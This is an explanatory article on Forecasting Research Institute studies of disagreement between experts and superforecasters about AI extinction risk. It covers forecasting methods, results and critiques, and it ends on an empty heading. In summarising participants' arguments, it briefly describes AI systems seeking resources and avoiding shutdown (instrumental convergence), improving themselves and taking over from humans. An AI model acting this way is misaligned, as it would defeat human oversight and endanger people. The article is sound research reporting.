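# Do Short-Term Questions Explain Disagreement About Long-Run AI Risk? Evidence from Forecasting Tournaments

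## What do forecasting studies of AI risk measure, and what is in dispute?

Forecasting studies of AI risk ask people to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster as grave as human extinction, usually by a fixed date such as 2100. Two of the most detailed come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania scholar of prediction who is now its chief scientist. One was a tournament with 169 participants that ran from June to October 2022. In the other, held in April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI tried to find out why they disagreed.

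Both studies drew on domain experts, who know a relevant field such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that in 2022 the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. It also reports that the best short-term question from the 2023 study would close only about 5% of the gap between that study's two sides.

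These figures measure what people believe. A median of 3% is the middle expert's estimate in 2022. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but these forecasts have no past cases to draw on. This raises the questions of why anyone should collect such numbers and how much the forecasters can know.

### Why ask about events that nobody can check for decades?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to a statement that will turn out true or false. The usual way to grade one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question always gives 0.25.

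A score on one question is weak evidence of a person's forecasting skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. With hundreds of questions, a researcher can check whether the events a person calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time (calibration), and whether the person gives higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored this way. The question resolves only once, in 2100, and if the answer is yes, no one will be alive to score the forecasts.

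FRI argues for asking anyway because people already act on such numbers without writing them down. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, pointed to congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI, where participants assume that the risk is big enough to matter but hardly anyone states the probability they have in mind. He compared this with inflation, where economists have surveyed professional forecasters regularly since the 1960s and can see how expectations shift. He wants a similar series for existential risk, but he says nobody yet knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that experts and superforecasters might both be wrong.

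Forecasting studies also face a trade-off between rigor and relevance, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* shortly before the tournament. Researchers can grade a question strictly if it resolves next year, but its bearing on long-run risk is open to argument. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, too late for the answers to be useful. The paper proposes that forecasters look for short-run events that serve as early signs of the long-run danger. For the long-run questions themselves, it proposes rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer, a method the three researchers named reciprocal scoring, which gives feedback within days. They concede that forecasters who agree under this method may share a mistake.

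FRI also intends the 2022 forecasts for long-term research. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as a stock of predictions that will let researchers compare accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Researchers need this record to learn, decades from now, whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

### How far does forecasting skill reach?

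The term "superforecaster" comes from a four-year tournament of geopolitical and economic questions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with a large pool of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and won, beating even intelligence analysts. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) credits the win to picking out the top 2% of the volunteers and putting them into teams where they could improve each other's judgment. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than the other participants, who were already a strong group. They were also more open-minded, had training in probability, worked in collaborative teams, and spent more time deliberating and revising their forecasts.

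The title therefore rests on performance in the contest, mostly over short horizons. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noted that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues report that questions stayed open for 214 days on average, and they describe the evidence on human forecasting in general as mostly geopolitical, over horizons of zero to two years.

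In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists how likely it was that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022. On both topics, forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons. Specialists remained more accurate than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, but not on borders (0.097 against 0.092). Error also grew about two and a half times as fast with the forecast horizon on borders as on nuclear weapons.

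These results are better than a thorough skeptic would predict, but they are weak evidence for trusting anyone's forecasts about 2100. The samples were 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The answer scale had steps of 0.1, so forecasters had to round small risks up or down, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose topics that change slowly and have known precedents. Countries had built nuclear weapons and borders had moved before, so a careful person in 1997 could reason from those cases.

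Long horizons also magnify small differences in estimates of annual risk. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of nuclear war. If the chance is 1% each year, independent from year to year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is under 10%. Ten years without a nuclear war would barely help distinguish between these estimates, because that outcome has a probability of about 90% under the first and 99% under the second.

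*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a count by Fye and coworkers in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those beyond ten years. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted time span. Muehlhauser, who reviewed such studies, was not convinced by the Fye study's comparison with random guessing. He thought old long-range forecasts can teach little because too many are vague (someone in 1964 foresaw "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988) and hardly any come with a stated degree of confidence.

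On AI, Hadshar grants in a joint post with FRI that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long ranges or events unlike those of the past. There isn't much more evidence for the experts' accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the scant evidence leans toward the superforecasters. It mentions a survey in which they beat academics at estimating the range of likely effects of development programmes two to nine years out, but notes that this is very different from forecasting biological catastrophes over a century.

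Incentives may also distort long-run forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) presents evidence that people's preference for sooner over later rewards distorts forecasts on the public site Metaculus, probably toward overstating risk and probably more at longer horizons. The larger distortion at longer horizons is still only an expectation, because most of the site's long-term questions have not yet resolved. FRI rewarded its long-run forecasts through reciprocal scoring, and it is unclear whether the same distortion would appear there.

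### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

If nobody can grade the long-run forecasts, the next best option is to find out what they depend on. FRI does this with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another happens.

Suppose Priya expects a friend for dinner and thinks there is a 65% chance he will be late if there is a rail strike and a 15% chance if there isn't. If she puts the chance of a strike at 10%, her overall forecast that he will be late should be 20%, because it has to equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each situation is (10% × 65% + 90% × 15% = 20%). Anyone who knows her conditional forecasts therefore knows in advance that she should move to 65% if she learns there is a strike and to 15% if she learns there isn't.

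A conditional forecast need not measure a causal effect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a steep carbon tax that politicians pass only once Florida is under water. Forecasts conditional on the tax would be bleak even if the tax itself helped, because its passage would be a sign that climate damage was already severe. A condition that is only a sign of trouble is still enough for a study of what would change people's minds.

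Participants in the 2023 study gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years. FRI calls this long-run question the ultimate question. Participants then gave the probability again, assuming that a particular event had happened by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer a person expects to change their probability for the ultimate question.

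A question is a crux if its answer would change a forecast of some other event, and most questions are not cruxes for anything. In an illustration by Karger and colleagues, the world economy has a 45% chance of growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 if AI does well on a demanding programming test by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. That chance is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series.

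How useful an event is as a crux also depends on how likely it is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that a forecaster can't expect to learn much by watching for it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far likelier but would shift the estimate only slightly. FRI weights the size of the shift by the probability of the event. Rosenberg and colleagues use a separate term, "red flags", for events that would cause large shifts, however unlikely they are.

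### Two readings of a lasting disagreement

Two invented forecasters, Mara and Jonas, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and 2% respectively. Both are watching for whether, by 2030, an AI system can improve its own code without human help. The gap of 18 percentage points between them can arise in two quite different ways.

| | They differ about the event: Mara | They differ about the event: Jonas | They differ about the risk either way: Mara | They differ about the risk either way: Jonas |
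|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 80% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 25% | 25% | 30% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it does not | 1% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Overall forecast | 20.2% | 2.2% | 20% | 2% |

If the two sides disagree only about whether the system will exist by 2030, their disagreement about the risk will end that year. Both will put the risk at 25% if the system exists and at 1% if it does not. The parameter reading predicts this pattern, since it holds that the two sides differ in their estimates of particular quantities or events, and that agreement on these would bring agreement on the risk.

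Mara and Jonas can agree completely about what will happen by 2030 and still disagree about the risk whether or not the system appears. In that case, learning the outcome may not narrow their disagreement on average. Mara starts at 20% and Jonas at 2%, a gap of 18 points. If the system appears, they move to 30% and 3%, a gap of 27 points. If it does not, they move to 10% and 1%, a gap of 9 points. The average gap is still 18 points. Both raise their estimates by half if the system appears and halve them if it does not, so their disagreement comes from their different starting estimates and not from how they interpret the event.

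On the worldview reading, real disputes about AI risk look like this because the sides start from different assumptions and disagree about what counts as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues mention possible sources of these differences, including how much people trust different kinds of argument and what they believe about human ingenuity and resilience. Such differences would show up on many subjects besides AI.

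The readings are harder to separate than the table suggests. Jonas may say 3% because he distrusts long chains of theoretical argument, because he expects governments to shut dangerous systems down in the 2040s, or because he thinks machines able to overpower humanity are centuries off. The last two reasons are expectations about events, so they belong to the parameter reading, but nothing that happens by 2030 will test them. A study that finds no good short-term cruxes therefore counts against the idea that the decisive events come early, but leaves open whether they come late or whether no event would be decisive. Rosenberg and colleagues treat short-term expectations, long-term expectations and worldviews as separate hypotheses, and add another, that the two sides had not understood each other.

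The case for the popular advice to wait a few years and see depends partly on how much of the disagreement about long-run AI risk short-term questions can explain, and on what sort of disagreement remains. That advice assumes that the evidence due in those years will bring the two sides closer. If short-term events settle little, the two camps will be about as far apart in 2030 as they are now, and governments and AI companies will have to choose policies while the experts still disagree. Karger described the possibility that only long-run expectations divide the sides as the more pessimistic one, because nobody could find out in the short run who is right.

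## What did the 2022 tournament find?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), FRI asked the same people about the next few years and about human extinction. The participants who worried most about AI in the long run mostly did not differ from the others in their short-term forecasts about AI. After four months of debate, with prizes for persuasion, participants still disagreed widely about 2100.

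Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice*, and many people cited them although they were only one person's estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that other estimates defined AI risk as anything from AI annoying people to AI wiping them out. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions so that people who disagreed would be answering the same question.

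### Who took part, and what did FRI pay them for?

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post with FRI reverses the two numbers, but its table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the superforecasters must be the larger group.

About 500 people applied, and two analysts used their publications and work history to decide who was an expert, with a third settling disagreements. FRI accepted more experts on AI than on climate because it asked more questions about AI, and it had only about ten experts on nuclear weapons. Karger calls the group a convenience sample because it consists of people willing to spend four months on the project.

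About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup, according to figures from the report that readers quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and gives existential risk unusual weight, so this difference probably biased the experts' estimates upward. Other self-selection would have brought the two groups' estimates closer together. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and he thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to forecast them.

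Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and could answer more. They worked in four stages. Each person first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each team read the forecasts and reasoning of other teams and revised once more. Participants had to give reasons for their probabilities, and by the end they had written more than five million words.

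For questions due in 2024 and 2030, FRI set aside prize money and used a proper scoring rule, under which people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is one such rule, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q* expects a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

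Because a prize payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, paying participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Karger and his co-workers had earlier tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, who forecast short-run events. A third were offered no reward, a third were offered money for accuracy, and a third were offered money for matching the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. The two groups offered money did about equally well, and both did better than the group offered none. This is decent evidence for the method, though only on questions that resolve soon. However, the forecasts FRI mainly reported are the participants' own answers, for which it offered no accuracy prize.

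Prizes for persuasion depended on teammates, who voted on which comments and explanations had been the most useful.

### The forecasts for 2100

FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted any fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. Neither definition matches that of "existential catastrophe" in the 2023 study.

These are the median forecasts for 2100. The expert forecasts for each risk come from specialists in that risk, and those for all causes combined come from all the experts in the tournament.

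| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% | below 0.001 | 0.9 |
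| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

Nuclear weapons divided the groups about as much as AI did when measured by ratio, but less when measured in percentage points. The experts' probability of nuclear extinction is about seven times the superforecasters', but only half a percentage point higher. Karger thinks the ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and the difference in points matters more to someone trying to bring a risk below a fixed level such as 5%. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

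The agreement on asteroids and other causes outside human control suggests that experts do not simply inflate every small probability. Karger's explanation is that people can estimate such risks from the geological and astronomical record, whereas nothing comparable exists for AI.

The tournament's results on biological risk are harder to interpret. FRI's funders worried that discussing the worst cases could spread dangerous ideas, so FRI left those questions out of the tournament and asked them only once, in a survey afterwards. In that survey, the superforecasters' medians for engineered and natural pathogens add up to 1.8% for a catastrophe and 0.012% for extinction. The tournament itself asked about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) gives the medians for 2100, which are 10.25% among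 experts and 4% among superforecasters for engineered pathogens, and 8.14% and 3.62% for all others. The experts' numbers are two to three times as high, a mild disagreement by the tournament's standards. But Clancy estimated that the annual extinction risk implied by the experts' forecasts is 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. His conclusion about whether to speed up science depends largely on which group he believes.

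Both groups put most of the risk of AI-caused extinction in the second half of the century. The AI experts' median forecast was 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050, while the superforecasters' was 0.0001% and 0.03%. Taken at face value, these medians imply that over 60% of the experts' risk, and more than 90% of the superforecasters', comes after 2050.

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so the 3% figure is the median of a small group. The level of all these estimates is also uncertain. FRI put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the experts and the superforecasters. After FRI showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. When FRI repeated the exercise without its lowest examples, several people picked the lowest number still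 on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and seen 2% and 1 in 30 million as equally good ways to express it. Participants in the tournament had thought much longer about the subject, and superforecasters use probabilities all the time, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But as of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tested that.

The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came after the tournament, when FRI asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons.

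### How far did the forecasts move?

In the first, private stage, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Nearly all of the movement in percentage points came from the experts. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

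Karger puts little weight on the change. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but the forecasters had spent months talking in teams. News during the tournament may have reassured the experts, regardless of what the superforecasters wrote. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which makes any comparison between the first and last stages shaky. Karger thinks most of those who left wouldn't have changed their minds anyway. If so, the published medians are sound, and the experts were, if anything, less persuadable than the tournament suggests.

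He also watched the arguments as they happened. In some, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they made no progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact the other person had missed, and that person revised their forecast.

In the journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the persistent disagreement would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, each treating the other side's views as information. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. In support, the paper cites two findings about the participants most convinced of AI risk. They gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but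 not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

The second finding is that, in both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though there were only five of those experts. As Hadshar's post points out, superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and many of them already knew each other from years of discussion. Predicting the opinions of people they know is a different skill from predicting future events.

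### Why didn't short-run forecasts account for the gap?

FRI ranked participants by how worried they were about AI, then compared the most and least worried thirds on the 45 shorter-run questions. The two groups' forecasts differed surprisingly little. Karger said that few, if any, of the questions had very different medians for the two groups.

This is the tournament's most direct evidence on the parameter reading, at least in its short-run form. If people feared AI because they expected rapid progress over the next few years, the worried third should have forecast more of it. They didn't, so the two groups' forecasts for 2024 and 2030 would prove about equally accurate, giving neither much reason to change its view. Karger called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would reveal who was right. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research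 Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed on most of the questions it covers. The experts expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost about $65 million, while the superforecasters expected $35 million. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050, respectively. Karger reads these as modest differences between two groups that both expected fast progress.

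The two groups disagreed as widely about the economy as about extinction. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Their forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do were fairly close, so they disagreed mainly about how those abilities would affect the world.

Their written arguments fit this pattern. Less worried participants argued that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down people in remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that regulators would keep AI away from critical systems. More worried participants replied that giving AI control of those systems would be too efficient to resist, that an AI might rapidly improve itself, and that it might need to succeed only once. A programming benchmark or the price of a training run in 2024 has little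 bearing on most of these arguments.

After the tournament, FRI also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and able enough to replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who took the survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption about timing, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', and the gap in percentage points was wider than before.

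That looks like strong evidence that timing wasn't the issue, but the follow-up question, as Hadshar's post quotes it, asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. The answers, 1% and 6%, match the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause. Some participants may have answered that broader question, in which case the assumption about AI changed their forecasts little. The result also depended on the milestone. When FRI asked participants to assume a year of 15% growth by 2070 instead, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was still 1%.

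Different expectations about growth could explain why people agree about the near future and disagree about the far one. Suppose one quantity grows by 10% a year and another by 20%. After two years they stand at 1.21 and 1.44 times their starting value, a difference that a noisy measurement could hide. After 78 years the second is nearly 900 times as large as the first. Karger suggested something similar, that early on a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. If this explanation is right, the two sides expect different things of the world, and the evidence will eventually distinguish between their views. The tournament can't separate this explanation from the journal article's, that opinions vary freely where nobody can check them, because both predict the same data.

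Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. If they disagreed only about AI, their estimates for AI and nuclear war should be only weakly related. The correlation could come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which would favor the worldview reading. It could also come from a specific belief about AI, since someone who expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build should give higher estimates for both AI and pandemics. Karger thinks it is impossible to separate these explanations with the tournament's data.

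The agreement on short-run questions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most people answered only some of the 45 questions, so each comparison rests on fewer forecasts than the headline medians do, and FRI had too little data to see whether short-run forecasts converged during the tournament. FRI wrote the questions to cover several fields and did not choose them to draw different forecasts from people who disagree about AI. It also did not ask participants how a given result would change their estimate of the long-run risk.

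### What did the critics object to?

Several participants complained that the discussion was thin. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. This participant's team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. Karger partly agreed, saying that some exchanges were excellent and others read like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he also said that critics of any study can claim people should have tried harder, and he believes this one got more work out of its experts than earlier studies of the same subjects. Clancy says participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

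The other complaint was that few participants had firsthand knowledge of machine learning. FRI's AI experts came from think tanks as well as universities and industry, and about 30 of them answered the AI risk questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. Perhaps the superforecasters didn't change their minds because nobody argued the case for concern well enough. One reader of the announcement also suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas, including AI doom, because joining a long tournament about the end of the world is odd for a busy academic but fairly normal for a superforecaster.

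If the critics were right, the gap should shrink once well-informed people argued about AI alone, at length and with some structure. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed its next study to test this. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, for which FRI sought out stronger advocates for the worried side and paired them with skeptics, most of whom had been superforecasters in the tournament.

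## Did the gap persist because the two sides misunderstood each other?

One explanation for the 2022 result is that the two sides never really took in each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Other readers suspected that the experts had talked too much with people who agreed with them and too little with thoughtful skeptics. In the 2023 collaboration, the two sides learned to state each other's case fairly well, but their views hardly converged.

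### How the 2023 collaboration worked

FRI ran the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, often under a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The 11 skeptics came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and FRI's staff or other participants had noticed that they collaborated well and explained their forecasts clearly. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted 11 people it expected to put the chance above 10%. It started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers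 who knew the subject. Several people in the concerned group also had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions, so both groups included good forecasters.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics had more to read. FRI asked them to start with *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why AI could make this century decisive for humanity, and other material the foundation's staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

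Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one person from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also opened forum threads on the main disputes and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative.

### How far did the forecasts move?

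Everyone gave a probability at the start and at the end that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six cited the early reactions of regulators and the public or the prospect of regulation.

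One of these three moved from 60% to 30%, citing a change in public opinion and a statement by leading figures in the field. Another moved from 25% to 20% because the reaction in recent months had been more serious than expected. This person had the middle forecast of the 11 at both the start and the end, so the concerned group's median fell because of one person's response to the news. If the three had kept their original forecasts, the median would still have been 25%.

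The third participant moved from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had left out. The skeptics may have prompted this, since they kept stressing that people would respond to danger, but the participant didn't say so.

The debate had some effect on other concerned participants. One went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions and forecasting exercises led them to give more weight to an AI takeover that leaves some humans alive. They now put about 10% on that outcome, so they had changed their mind more about the form of the disaster than about its likelihood. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than they had thought. The last went from 4% to 2.4% and gave no reason.

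Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The largest rise in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from someone who had started to worry about a period in which AI systems are gaining control over humans but are not yet clearly superior. Another skeptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

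A third forecaster noticed that they saw a 50% chance of revising their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, which meant that it was already too low. They raised it twice, the second time with what they admitted was "very little in the way of logic". The final figure was 100 times the original but still only one in a million. Differences between forecasts this small are probably weak evidence of what the forecasters believe.

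The two groups were also closer at their edges than their medians were. By the end, the most worried skeptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried concerned participant put it at 2.4%.

Some of the apparent disagreement might come from how the ultimate question defined existential catastrophe. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He thinks AI systems that seized power would probably run a booming economy and keep some humans around, so neither extinction nor collapse would follow. Someone with this view could be very worried about AI and still give a fairly low answer.

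Earlier in the same exchange, Josh Rosenberg of FRI had pointed out that the study also included a question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The concerned group's estimate was therefore 32 times the skeptics', down from about 170 times on the extinction question, but the gap in percentage points was wider. This shows that the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. It doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because a takeover that kills few people would not count under either question.

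So little movement is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 completed projects. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the matter was complicated. These figures probably make the method look more effective than it is, because they leave out people whose projects were never finished. Scholars in these projects can also run a study together and look at the result. FRI's participants could not do this, because the event they disagreed about lies decades away.

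### Could each side state the other's case?

The calls gave participants practice in summarizing their opponents' views. After the project, FRI tested how well they could do this by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers into themes and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view. One idea that came up repeatedly was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

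| Argument | Whose argument | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100 | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is much harder than killing a large number | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably learn to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm people on a large scale | Skeptics | Only in a few answers |
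| AI that dangerous will not arrive by 2100 | Skeptics | Only in a few answers |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology | Concerned | Yes |
| AI progress is fast and likely to continue | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody yet knows how to make AI pursue the goals people intend | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition gives developers reasons to be careless | Concerned | Yes |
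| Survival would require many things to go right | Concerned | No |

The match is good. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Blake (all names are aliases), even adopted the other side's tone and complained on its behalf about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" of instrumental convergence.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument matters because it reverses the skeptics' main one. A concerned participant called Teshi explained that skeptics list the events that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while people like Teshi do the same with the events that must all happen for humanity to survive. If there are four independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all four happen is about 6%. The risk of extinction is then about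 6% if all four are needed for extinction, and about 94% if all four are needed for survival.

Instead of that argument, the skeptics attributed to the concerned group one it had hardly stressed, that people should be very careful about extremely dangerous outcomes even when they are unlikely. Some skeptics may therefore have heard a case for precaution when the concerned group was arguing that disaster is the default outcome. A person can accept the case for precaution without changing their forecast. Blake thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

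Participants mostly viewed the other group favorably. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some on each side complained that the other misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. FRI never asked directly whether participants felt the other group understood them.

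Rosenberg and colleagues describe the evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because FRI's own staff sorted the answers and judged how well they matched. A harder test would have been to ask judges to guess which side wrote each summary, without telling them.

### Weaknesses of the test

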